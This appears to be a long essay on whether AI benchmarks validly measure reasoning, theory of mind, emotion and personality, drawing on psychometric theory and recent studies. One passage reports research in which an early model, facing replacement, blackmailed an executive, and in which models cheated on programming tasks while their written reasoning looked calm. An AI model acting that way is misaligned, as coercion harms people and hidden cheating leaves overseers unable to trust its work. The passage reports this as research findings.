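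Suppose a firm wants a model to fill in its clients' tax forms because the model scored 90% on a reasoning benchmark. The firm assumes that the scoring was correct, that the model would do as well on other questions of the same kind, that success on them depends on reasoning, and that this reasoning carries over to tax forms. It also assumes that the remaining errors are acceptable, given who will bear the consequences. Each assumption needs its own evidence, and the one about errors also needs a value judgment. The same score might justify using the model to draft forms for an accountant but not to file them unchecked. Validating a score for a particular use suits a buyer or a regulator better than someone who wants to know whether the model reasons, regardless of its use.

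In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of thinking to AI. They criticize the use of narrow benchmarks, such as graduate-level exam questions, to support broad claims about general reasoning. Their framework starts by stating exactly what is being claimed about the system, then connects that claim to the evidence. For example, a high mathematics score might show broad reasoning ability or only skill at mathematics tests. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief on the framework from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, warns against concluding that a system reasons like an expert mathematician just because it solves Mathematical Olympiad problems. Expert reasoning also takes common sense, adaptability and an ability to monitor one's own thinking. A model may well have these abilities, but original research would be better evidence of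 them than contest problems.

### A trait that causes the score

In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) defend the much simpler view that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Borsboom explains the reasoning at greater length in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, and quotes Messick's definition as the view furthest from his own. He thinks Messick confused validity with validation. On his account, validation is the work of finding out whether a test is valid, and the evidence can be strong or weak. Validity is a fact about the test, whether or not anybody has found good evidence for it.

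Borsboom mocks the idea that validity belongs to interpretations of test scores by inventing a "number test" in which people write down a number between 70 and 130. He interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute, and the evidence for this interpretation is excellent. That makes the interpretation valid even though the test obviously isn't.

His more serious objection is that a test can correlate with an attribute without measuring it. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80 in the general population, but bathroom scales don't measure height. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning may correlate perfectly, since both depend on how strong the discharge was and how far away it happened, but a device that measures the thunder doesn't measure the lightning. A test can also measure an attribute without correlating with it. If a set of rods all have exactly the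 same length, readings from a metre stick can't correlate with length, although the stick measures each rod correctly.

Borsboom's causal claim is only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their IQ scores. He considers it meaningless or false to say that John's intelligence causes John's score. For a reasoning benchmark to be valid in this sense, AI models would have to differ in a real attribute, reasoning ability, and those differences would have to cause the differences in their scores. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study the processes through which the attribute affects the score. This is easier in one respect with machines, because researchers can alter a component of a neural network and run the test again, which they can rarely do with a brain. As with factor analysis, though, even a valid test in this sense would only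 compare models and wouldn't identify a process of reasoning inside any of them.

### Freiesleben's four steps

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that AI researchers should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account. He finds it unclear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. Researchers who study the internal workings of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition, the Golden Gate Bridge or facts about Paris. A defender of the causal view could stop speaking of measuring capabilities in models, but Freiesleben thinks such language is too useful for describing and predicting what models do. The defender could instead identify a capability with behaviour, but good behaviour on one set of tasks doesn't cause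 good behaviour on another, so only a network of correlations would remain.

Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane define validity so broadly, including ethics and consequences, that it is hard to see where anyone establishes it. They also say little about what reasoning is. Freiesleben notes that Kane himself thought inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

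His case against the causal view is stronger as practical advice than as philosophy. Borsboom could accept that nobody has yet shown that models have an attribute of reasoning, and conclude that nobody yet knows whether any reasoning benchmark is valid for them. A standard isn't wrong just because it is hard to meet. But researchers have to decide what to test next, and a network gives them more guidance than the instruction to find the real attribute.

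Freiesleben's procedure begins with the network, before anyone writes a test. For reasoning, he proposes the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which many psychologists regard as the best-supported account of human cognitive abilities. The theory puts a general factor at the top, broad abilities in the middle and narrow abilities at the bottom. The broad abilities include reasoning, working memory (holding and using information over a short time), processing speed and long-term retrieval. Freiesleben treats the narrow abilities as tasks, such as continuing a sequence or solving a syllogism. He expects reasoning to correlate positively with working memory and to be independent of emotional intelligence, roughly the ability to recognise and handle emotions.

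Freiesleben bases the expected independence on separate research, not on the three-level theory. If the general factor influences every ability below it, those abilities should all correlate positively, so the prediction works only if emotional intelligence lies outside the theory. A developer who considers emotional intelligence another cognitive ability would predict a positive correlation, and the same result would then count for the benchmark on one network and against it on the other.

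The next step is to write a benchmark for each task. If the task is continuing sequences, one item might be to give the number that follows 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, which is 21. The items have to represent the task fairly and must not have appeared in the models' training text. Two independently written benchmarks for that task should give similar results. If people plan to use the scores for a practical purpose, the scores should also predict success at it.

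In the third step, a researcher combines the task scores into a weighted average called "reasoning", calculates it for many models, and compares it with scores for the other abilities. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske standardized this kind of check in 1959. It looks for strong correlations between measures that should be related, called convergent evidence, and weak correlations between measures that should not, called discriminant evidence. Campbell and Fiske also recommended measuring each trait by several methods, because two multiple-choice tests may correlate just because some test-takers are good at multiple choice. In Freiesleben's example, the reasoning scores should rise with working memory and show no relation to emotional intelligence. If they don't, the fourth step is to revise the benchmarks or the network and repeat the process. A researcher who succeeds can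 say that the benchmark measures reasoning relative to that network.

Freiesleben knows that he is applying a theory of human abilities to something very different, and he allows that the right network for models may differ from the one in that theory. Starting with a human theory keeps the technical meaning of "reasoning" close to what people expect the word to mean. But it doesn't guarantee that a human test measures the same thing in models, which psychologists would treat as a question of measurement invariance.

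### High on reasoning, low on working memory

Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which Freiesleben uses as his example of a conflict between theory and data. How surprising this is depends on how strongly the two abilities correlate. If both follow a bell curve in people and correlate at 0.5, about 1% of people whose reasoning is two standard deviations above average will have working memory at least one standard deviation below average. At a correlation of 0.8, fewer than one in 100,000 will. One unusual model is therefore weak evidence against a moderate correlation, and researchers would need to test many different models to find out whether the correlation fails for models in general.

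If the prediction fails, the result alone doesn't show why. Philosophers call this the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, so a failure shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is false. The prediction here depends on three assumptions: that the reasoning benchmark measures reasoning in models, that the memory benchmark measures working memory in models, and that the two abilities are related in models as they are in humans. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that when two tests of the same construct fail to correlate as expected, there is no way to know whether the fault lies in one test, the other test or the formulation of the construct.

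More experiments can help narrow down the explanation. If the model's reasoning score drops sharply on new problems of the same kind, the reasoning benchmark was probably measuring familiarity with the old ones. If its memory score rises sharply when researchers reword the instructions, the memory benchmark was partly measuring something else. If both benchmarks pass such checks, the theory, which was developed for humans, may not hold for machines. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can look back at them, and the text might do much of what working memory does for a person. Researchers could test this by preventing the model from writing out its steps and checking whether its reasoning gets worse.

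What the model does so well may also not be reasoning. On Borsboom's view this is a separate factual question, because people and models either share an attribute or have two different ones. On the network account it is hard to separate from the possibility that the theory is wrong for machines. Freiesleben says that revising the network changes the meaning of the construct, so a researcher who deletes the link to working memory has also changed what she means by "reasoning". It would then seem that the same findings could be described either as machines reasoning without much working memory or as machines doing something other than reasoning.

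Cronbach and Meehl's example suggests a partial answer. They imagine a researcher who takes intelligence to be skill with words, because his verbal tests correlate with one another. He then finds that a block puzzle, explained entirely in mime, depends strongly on the same factor, so he has to revise his view. We would naturally say that he had learned something about intelligence, since most of the network still held. Similarly, if models showed nearly all the expected relations except the one with working memory, we could reasonably say that we had learned something about reasoning. If they showed hardly any, using the word "reasoning" would mislead people about what else to expect from a model. Between these extremes, people may have to decide how to extend the word, as Putnam thought they would with his robots.

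Freiesleben thinks researchers should usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are still learning how to design them. That is sensible for now, but if it became a permanent rule, no evidence about machines could count against the human theory. Cronbach and Meehl limited such defenses, holding that nobody can keep claiming that a test reflects a construct when the results are repeatedly negative.

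### Whether correlations can pick out a trait

Borsboom would say that this procedure doesn't establish a referent, the thing in the world that a word stands for. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning but refer to the same planet, Venus. In a network, "intelligence" means whatever has certain relations to other things, but that description may fit several attributes or none. Suppose that, in the network, intelligence correlates positively with general knowledge and negatively with criminal behaviour. Years of schooling might fit that description just as well. Borsboom thinks theories in psychology are too loose to do better, and calls them "nomological sketchwork".

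Freiesleben replies that this is a problem with existing networks, not with networks as such. Psychologists have trouble getting the same people to sit dozens of tests, but researchers can easily run many more benchmarks on the same model. He also argues that any real causal structure behind the scores would produce systematic correlations, so a good fit with the network is at least necessary for there to be such a structure. Even if there is none, the fit still gives us some justification for describing models in psychological terms.

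Extra links help rule out rivals. Years of schooling, for example, would probably predict performance on unfamiliar puzzles less well than intelligence does. But they help much less when the rivals all rise together, as they often do in language models, because larger models trained on more data tend to be better at most things. This resembles thunder and lightning, where one discharge produces both. Further benchmarks may only add more correlations of the same kind. To separate the rivals, researchers would have to intervene, for instance by training a model intensively on one ability and seeing which others improve. This is compatible with Cronbach and Meehl, who considered a retest after an experimental intervention more powerful than a simple retest, and who recommended watching how people arrive at their answers.

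Fit with the network is not strictly necessary either. Cronbach and Meehl point out that two tests of the same construct can correlate weakly if some other attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. Borsboom could also object to the weighted average in Freiesleben's third step. He compares such averages to socioeconomic status, which researchers calculate from income, education and neighbourhood. He calls this indexing, not measurement, because the parts determine the total and no underlying attribute causes the parts. An index of reasoning might still predict very well what a model can do, but if "reasoning" meant only this average, there would be no further trait for the benchmark to measure.

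### What benchmark developers do

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish between a broad background concept, its explicit definition, the instrument and the resulting measurements. They observe that machine-learning researchers seem to go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Freiesleben would put the network between those two steps.

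Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks gives a rough idea of how often benchmark developers skip validation steps. They drew the benchmarks from 46,114 conference papers published between 2018 and 2024, so the review misses many that companies released elsewhere. The reviewers counted even modest evidence of validity, such as a suggestion that the design better captured what users want. Only 35.2% of the articles compared their benchmark with others that target similar abilities, which is roughly the minimum Cronbach and Meehl would require. Just 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, although many of the claims are about which model is better.

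Another weakness is that researchers in 12.3% of the articles took their questions solely from datasets that were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% they did so in part. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. Such an exam uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model performs with large numbers.

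Bean and colleagues' eight recommendations include defining the phenomenon, measuring only that phenomenon, checking whether the questions were in the training text, and analysing the model's errors. They apply these to GSM8K and conclude that it is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. Its developers attributed its difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, and Bean and colleagues would have liked separate estimates of the two. Models scored markedly lower on a newly written set of similar questions, which suggests that the originals were in some models' training text.

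Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) carried out a large convergent and discriminant check in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings, and grouped them by the concept each was said to measure. Reasoning benchmarks ranked the models similarly, which is good convergent evidence. But their rankings often matched those from knowledge benchmarks just as closely, so the reasoning benchmarks failed the discriminant check.

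The researchers got a similar result from individual questions. They predicted which questions each model would get right, using either one latent variable for a pair of benchmarks or a separate variable for each. Their measure of accuracy runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. Separate variables improved it by only 0.011 on average for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a real difference, since separate variables improved accuracy by 0.062 for benchmarks of refusing harmful requests paired with benchmarks of wrongly refusing harmless ones.

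Desai and colleagues also found the problem that Campbell and Fiske warned about. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. The accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to answer who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

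Reasoning and knowledge may still be distinct in language models, because Desai and colleagues did not remove the influence of general ability, which may raise scores on almost everything and hide smaller differences between abilities. They suggest subtracting this shared component before comparing the benchmarks. Psychologists also often fall short of the standard that AI researchers miss. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify validity with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. A developer who uses one of those measures on a model may be using a test that nobody has properly validated for people either.

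## Traits defined partly by bodies, feelings and social life

In Cronbach and Meehl's example, students' sweaty palms were part of the evidence that a test measured anxiety. Nobody can repeat this check on a language model, which has no body. But many traits have little to do with bodily responses, so how much the lack of a body matters depends on the trait, and often on which part of it someone wants to attribute.

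The table divides four traits into parts that psychologists commonly include in them, although they disagree about the details, especially for empathy.

| Trait | Part of the definition | Refers to a body | Refers to felt experience | Refers to standing among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive inference | Drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are | No | No | No |
| Theory of mind | Working out what others believe, want or feel | No | No | No |
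| | Using this to deal with them | No | No | Sometimes |
| Empathy | Recognising what someone else feels | No | No | No |
| | Sharing the feeling | Partly | Yes | No |
| | Caring about the person and wanting to help | No | Usually | Partly |
| Extraversion | Seeking company and talking a lot | No | Partly | Yes |
| | Taking the lead in groups | No | No | Yes |
| | Being active and energetic | Yes | Partly | No |
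| | Often feeling cheerful or excited | Partly | Yes | No |

The definition of deductive reasoning doesn't depend on what does the reasoning. Anyone or anything that concludes that the blue key is in the drawer, because it is a spare and all the spares are there, has made a deduction. Extraversion, by contrast, is defined largely by social life. A chatbot may write in a chatty style and answer questionnaire items about parties, but it has never had to choose between going to a party and staying home. Theory of mind and empathy involve both inference and feeling, and the two can occur separately. A manager can work out that a colleague is upset without feeling upset herself or wanting to help.

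### What a missing body might rule out

Supporters of embodied cognition hold that the body shapes thought, or even forms part of it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) review a version of this argument about reasoning. On this view, people develop their thinking by handling things and taking part in shared, rule-governed practices, whereas text-based models learn from the written traces of those practices. Freire and colleagues take this as a further reason to deny that such models have a human form of reasoning. That may be right, but it is a modest conclusion. How someone acquired an ability is a different question from what the ability is, since a person can learn chess from a book and still play it.

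The symbol grounding problem concerns how symbols get their meaning. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each definition would lead only to more symbols, never to the things they stand for. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller later imagined a clever octopus that listens in on messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and then impersonates one of the pair. It can keep up small talk, but it fails when a good answer depends on circumstances it could not observe.

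Freire and colleagues point out that this argument assumes a theory on which words get their meaning from their relation to things and to speakers' intentions. Under a rival theory, conceptual role semantics, the meaning of "dog" depends on the inferences it supports, such as the inference that a dog is an animal. A system could learn many such inferences from text. Freire and colleagues doubt that this theory fits language models, but they also describe a small model that learned only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board from strings of symbols, and when researchers altered this representation, its moves changed accordingly. The model had therefore learned to represent the state of the game, though it had no connection to a physical board. Many current models also train on images and sound, so the octopus comparison fits them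 less well.

Grounding hardly matters for pure deduction. Someone who doesn't know what a blicket is can still see that if all blickets are daxes and this is a blicket, then this is a dax. Grounding matters more for empathy, because someone who has never felt grief may know only what people say about it.

Another argument is that some acts depend on social practice. A parrot that says "I promise" has not made a promise, because a promise creates an obligation that other people can hold the speaker to. Likewise, leading a group requires the group to accept the leader. The argument is strong for the social parts of extraversion. Some philosophers extend it to reasoning because people learn from one another what counts as a good reason, but a proof's validity does not depend on whether its author belongs to the community that set the standard.

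### Functionalism and unusual bodies

A functionalist replies that a trait is defined by what it does. Clocks can run on springs, quartz or dripping water, and all are clocks because they keep time. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Putnam argued in the 1960s that pain is similar, since an octopus can presumably be in pain although its nervous system is very different from ours. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, give a social example. They attribute collective fear to a group under threat, even though no single body contains that fear, because the members' attention narrows to the danger and the group makes decisions faster.

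The functionalist reply works well for deduction and for working out what others think, but less well for extraversion. Functionalism does not require a system to be made of a particular material, but if part of a trait's function is to seek out company, the system still has to do that. A robot that seeks people out might qualify as extraverted, but a program that only answers when someone types to it probably would not.

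The reply is controversial when applied to shared feeling. The philosopher John Searle held that consciousness depends on the causal powers of biological mechanisms, and that a computer simulation of those mechanisms would no more be conscious than a simulated storm would be wet. Freire and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of the physical detail consciousness requires. Until somebody does, neither functionalism nor Searle's view can settle whether a machine could share someone's grief.

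Another reply is that no particular sense or movement is necessary for understanding or reasoning, as people with unusual bodies or senses show. In 1985 the psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman described a girl, blind from birth, who used "look" for exploring things with her own hands but understood that other people look with their eyes. Blind people also learn a great deal about colour from what others say. The French editor Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking one eyelid after a stroke paralysed almost his entire body. Physical energy may not be essential to extraversion either, since paralysis does not by itself turn an outgoing person into an introvert.

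These cases show that a typical human body isn't required, but a language model differs from a typical human far more than these people do. The blind girl could touch and hear, and she had a family. Bauby had lived in an ordinary body for over forty years. People can do without any one of these things, but that doesn't show that a system could do without all of them.

### What the false-belief task was for

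Researchers have tested theory of mind in language models more than any other social trait. The tests usually start from a story for children. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. Most three-year-olds say the box, where the marble is, and most five-year-olds say the basket. Psychologists made Sally's belief false because a child could answer a question about a true belief correctly just by saying where the marble is.

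Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, criticise researchers for treating success on a false-belief task as the ability to attribute false beliefs, and that ability as having a theory of mind. They compare the task with the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises its reflection by touching a red dot on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm whenever it detects a red dot, but we could still learn something about children from the test. They think much of the dispute arises because "the model has theory of mind" can mean either that the model gives the answers people give or that it also reaches them by the same computation. Most of the favourable evidence supports only the first, weaker claim.

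Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, altered stories that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had passed. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. The model correctly gave "chocolate" a 99% probability of completing "She believes that the bag is full of". It still gave "chocolate" 95% when the bag was transparent, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself, though in both cases she would know it held popcorn. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average score. If a machine can multiply 5 by 5 but fails completely at 213 times 261, it probably memorised the easy answers.

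*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT and Llama models with 1,907 people. All the models did almost perfectly on standard false-belief stories, including new ones. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony and hints, but badly on stories about social blunders, such as Lisa calling Jill's curtains horrible when Jill has just bought them. Asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't include this information. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it always answered correctly, so its earlier errors came from being too cautious about committing to an answer. Llama-2 70B did better than people on the original question, but possibly only because it tended to answer that characters didn't know things, which was always correct in these stories.

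Strachan and colleagues also confirmed that GPT models did poorly on altered stories like Ullman's, but the 757 people who tried them failed on half of the alterations too. Failing an alteration that many adults also fail doesn't by itself show that a model lacks theory of mind. The story with the transparent bag also requires some physical common sense. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the stories step by step and concluded that models often failed because they didn't infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. This is a real weakness, though not clearly one in reasoning about minds.

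### Knowing what others think and acting on it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found that some older models could predict what another player would do but didn't use the prediction. In people, we take for granted that the two abilities go together. The paper calls predicting others "literal" theory of mind and adapting to them "functional" theory of mind. Over 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move, Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's moves with 96.8% accuracy, yet did little better than a player who chose at random. A win scored one point and a loss minus one, and the model averaged 0.97 points a round less than perfect play. Acting on its own predictions would have cut that gap to about 0.05 points.

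*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in newer models. The models control agents in a simulated house, where each agent has private information and can send only a few messages. The researchers kept only tasks that agents could complete when they shared all the information. On the hard tasks, seven models averaged 45% on questions about what their partners knew, but none completed any task in all three attempts. A program wrote these tasks using examples that models had mostly failed, which makes the zero less surprising. On the standard tasks, Google's Gemini-Pro showed the opposite pattern. It completed 39.2% of the tasks on average but answered only 27.5% of the questions about its partners' knowledge correctly.

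*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could give Sally a particular belief, rather than just say what she believes, by moving objects and sending people in and out of rooms. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the belief questions correctly for 355 of 440 false-belief tasks but produced the required beliefs in only 209. GPT-5 had no such gap, answering correctly for 338 and producing the required beliefs in 350. It was also the only model to beat the 40 human participants, who had all passed two easy trial tasks. However, its success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base.

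Prompting can also reduce the gap. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points a round as the employee. When it had to predict the employer's choice first, it averaged 27.8, about the human level. But the same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from 14.2 to 22.4 even though its predictions were worse than chance, so a higher score does not necessarily come from better mind-reading. GPT-5 matched people without the prompt. In rock-paper-scissors it beat them, adjusting its play to how sophisticated its opponent was.

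The failure to act on predictions therefore looks like a weakness of particular models and prompts rather than a result of lacking a body.

### Influencing people and living among them

A system can also affect people without working out what they think. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, to persuade a simple program to choose policy A from three policies. The program preferred C at first, switched to B if it was told everything, and chose A only if it was told a well-chosen selection of facts. When the persuaders could see what the program knew and valued, o3 succeeded in 65% of games and people in 22%. When they had to find out by asking, people succeeded in 29% and o3 in 6%, which was no better than chance. On average, o3 asked fewer questions than people and revealed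 twice as many facts.

Moore and colleagues then replaced the program with people playing an assigned role. Without seeing what these people knew or wanted, o3 succeeded in 51% of games and human persuaders in 34%, although this difference could be due to chance. People are more forthcoming than the program, and rhetoric can sway them, so a model's success with people is weak evidence of theory of mind. o3's failure with the program is also hard to interpret. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have failed because it planned badly over several steps.

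None of these tests measures whether a model takes part in social life in the sense that matters for promises. Predicting what people will do doesn't require taking part in their lives, just as a viewer can predict the characters in a soap opera very well. In Slater and colleagues' task, the other characters go wherever the model sends them. A human player who cheats a friend may lose the friend, but o3 loses nothing if a stranger feels misled.

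However, the social-practice argument doesn't rule out machines permanently. Companies have no bodies or feelings, but they can owe money and break contracts because the law treats them as able to. If practice creates this kind of standing, people could extend it to AI systems. A system with that standing could make a binding promise, though this wouldn't make it sociable or give it feelings for anyone.

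### "Cognitive" empathy and "functional" emotion

Researchers can attribute one part of a trait to an AI system and leave the rest open. "Cognitive empathy" means recognising what someone else feels, and the term is useful because psychologists already distinguish it from shared feeling and concern in people. A skilled con man, for example, may recognise his victims' feelings very well without being concerned for them. Researchers who say that a model has cognitive empathy are predicting that it will notice when a customer is distressed, but not that it will avoid taking advantage of her. The term becomes misleading when a company tests only this part of empathy and then advertises an "empathetic" assistant.

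"Functional emotion" is harder to assess. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They derived a pattern for each emotion by averaging the model's internal activity over that emotion's stories and subtracting the average for all the emotions. The patterns also responded to situations outside the stories. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* reports that when a user described taking larger and larger doses of Tylenol, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker.

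The researchers then artificially strengthened or weakened the patterns. In one test, an early version of the model, acting as a company's email assistant, learned that an executive who was about to replace it was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. According to Goldenberg and Gross, this rose to 72% when the researchers strengthened "desperate" and suppressed "calm", and fell to zero when they did the opposite. In tests on impossible programming tasks, strengthening "desperate" made the model cheat more often, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed. "Desperate" passes Dennett's test quite well because it predicts behaviour that a reader of the text would miss.

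Sofroniew and colleagues define functional emotions as patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people under the influence of an emotion and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. They say this doesn't imply any feeling. Goldenberg and Gross object that the definition omits most of what emotions do. Fear, for example, also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and persists for a while, and they see no evidence of such changes in Claude. Their objection is functionalist, because they don't require a face, a racing heart or even conscious feeling for an emotion.

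I find their case only partly convincing. They object that Claude's pattern for each emotion is too consistent, since brain activity during human fear varies widely, but this is hard to reconcile with their view that an emotion can take any physical form. They also argue that the network's structure stays fixed while it runs, but an emotion pattern could still change how much weight the model gives to different parts of a text, which researchers could measure. In one programming test, the "desperate" pattern rose after each failure and subsided once a cheat had worked, which looks rather like an episode of emotion. However, Sofroniew and colleagues found no emotional state that persisted in the model's activity, and the same patterns also respond to the feelings of users and fictional characters. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor. If that comparison is right, it is more accurate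 to say that the model is acting on a representation of desperation than that it is desperate.

The adjective "functional" can also hide a disagreement. For a functionalist, a state that did everything fear does would be fear, so the adjective would add nothing. For Searle, it might still be only an imitation. Both could accept that Claude has "functional emotions" and mean incompatible things. The word also marks the more demanding claim in research on theory of mind but the weaker one in research on emotion. A researcher can avoid the problem by naming the function, for instance by saying that a certain pattern makes cheating more likely after repeated failure. That finding doesn't settle whether the model suffers, and neither does calling the state "functional".

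Saying that an AI system has part of extraversion adds little. If we set aside company, energy and cheerfulness, only a talkative style remains, and "talkative" already describes that.

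## Whether a human test measures the same thing in a machine

A program with no social life can still fill in an extraversion questionnaire, and a researcher can add up its answers just as she would a person's. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) compares this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of 0 wouldn't mean that the robot had died.

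Most personality questionnaires that researchers give to language models measure the Big Five traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other unpleasant emotions). Psychologists worked out what the scores mean by studying a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. A language model doesn't belong to that population, so the items may work differently for it, much as a university entrance exam would be a poor measure of a six-year-old's ability. Sühr and colleagues call this a population mismatch. They also warn of a construct mismatch, because the Big Five summarise how people differ from one another and models may differ in other ways. Recalibrating the items on models might correct a population mismatch but not a construct mismatch.

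### What has to be equal

Psychologists have a formal condition for moving a test from one group to another, called measurement invariance. William Meredith defined it in 1993 as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every trait level y and every group g. Here X is the set of answers, ξ is the trait, and F is the distribution of the answers. In words, once we know a respondent's level of the trait, knowing the respondent's group tells us nothing more about the likely answers. The groups may still differ in the trait itself. Salespeople may be more extraverted than librarians on average, but a salesperson and a librarian who are equally extraverted must have the same chance of giving each answer.

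To test the condition, researchers usually assume a simple equation for each item:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + noise

This is the equation of factor analysis with an intercept added. If the trait is scaled so that the average person is at 0, the intercept is the average person's expected answer. The loading is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. Researchers then check in stages how much of the equation is the same in both groups.

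| Level of invariance | What is the same in both groups | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which traits | The general pattern of the answers, but no scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences within each group, and how the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The groups' average levels of the trait |

Suppose the item "I start conversations", answered on a scale from 1 to 5, has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5 for people. A person one unit above average in extraversion will answer about 3.5. If models have the same loading but an intercept of 4, a model with a trait level of 0 will answer about 4 and look more extraverted than that person, although it is less so. Two models one unit apart will still differ by about 0.5, as two people would, so differences among models can be interpreted in the same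 way as differences among people. But if the loading for models is only 0.1, those two models will differ by about 0.1, and a researcher who uses the human loading will conclude that they are only a fifth of a unit apart.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) requires at least scalar invariance for claims about average levels, such as "This chatbot is more agreeable than the average person." Because questionnaire answers are ordered categories, Lin says the usual requirement is threshold invariance, which means that people and models must switch from "agree" to "strongly agree" at the same level of the trait. A researcher who describes a single model without comparing it to anything doesn't need invariance, but still needs evidence that the questionnaire measures something in that model.

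### How to look average without a personality

Some people choose "agree" whatever the item says, so psychologists include reversed items, such as "I am reserved" in a questionnaire on extraversion. When answers run from 1 to 5, they subtract the answer to a reversed item from 6, so that a high score always means more of the trait.

Suppose a model answers 4, "agree", to both "I am outgoing" and "I am reserved". Reverse scoring changes the second answer to 2, so the model's extraversion score is (4 + 2)/2 = 3, the middle of the scale. Any other constant answer would give the same result, because an answer of c becomes (c + 6 − c)/2 = 3. People's average scores on the Big Five are also near the middle, from 2.89 to 3.66 in one sample that Sühr and colleagues cite. A researcher could therefore report that the model has a normal human personality when it merely answers 4 to every item.

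The same habit can also look like a distinctive personality. On a test with eight ordinary items and two reversed ones, the model would score (8 × 4 + 2 × 2)/10 = 3.6 and seem fairly outgoing. With two ordinary items and eight reversed ones, it would score 2.4 and seem rather shy.

Some language models tend to agree with questionnaire items even when the items contradict each other. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave three models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire that over a million people had taken online. For each respondent, they flipped the scores on the reversed items, where agreeing indicates less of the trait, and subtracted the average of those scores from the average on the ordinary items. Someone who answers consistently gets about 0, and a program that always strongly agrees gets 4. People averaged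 close to 0, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got about 1.5, and GPT-4 got 0.6. GPT-4's result isn't especially unusual, since about one person in nine scored higher.

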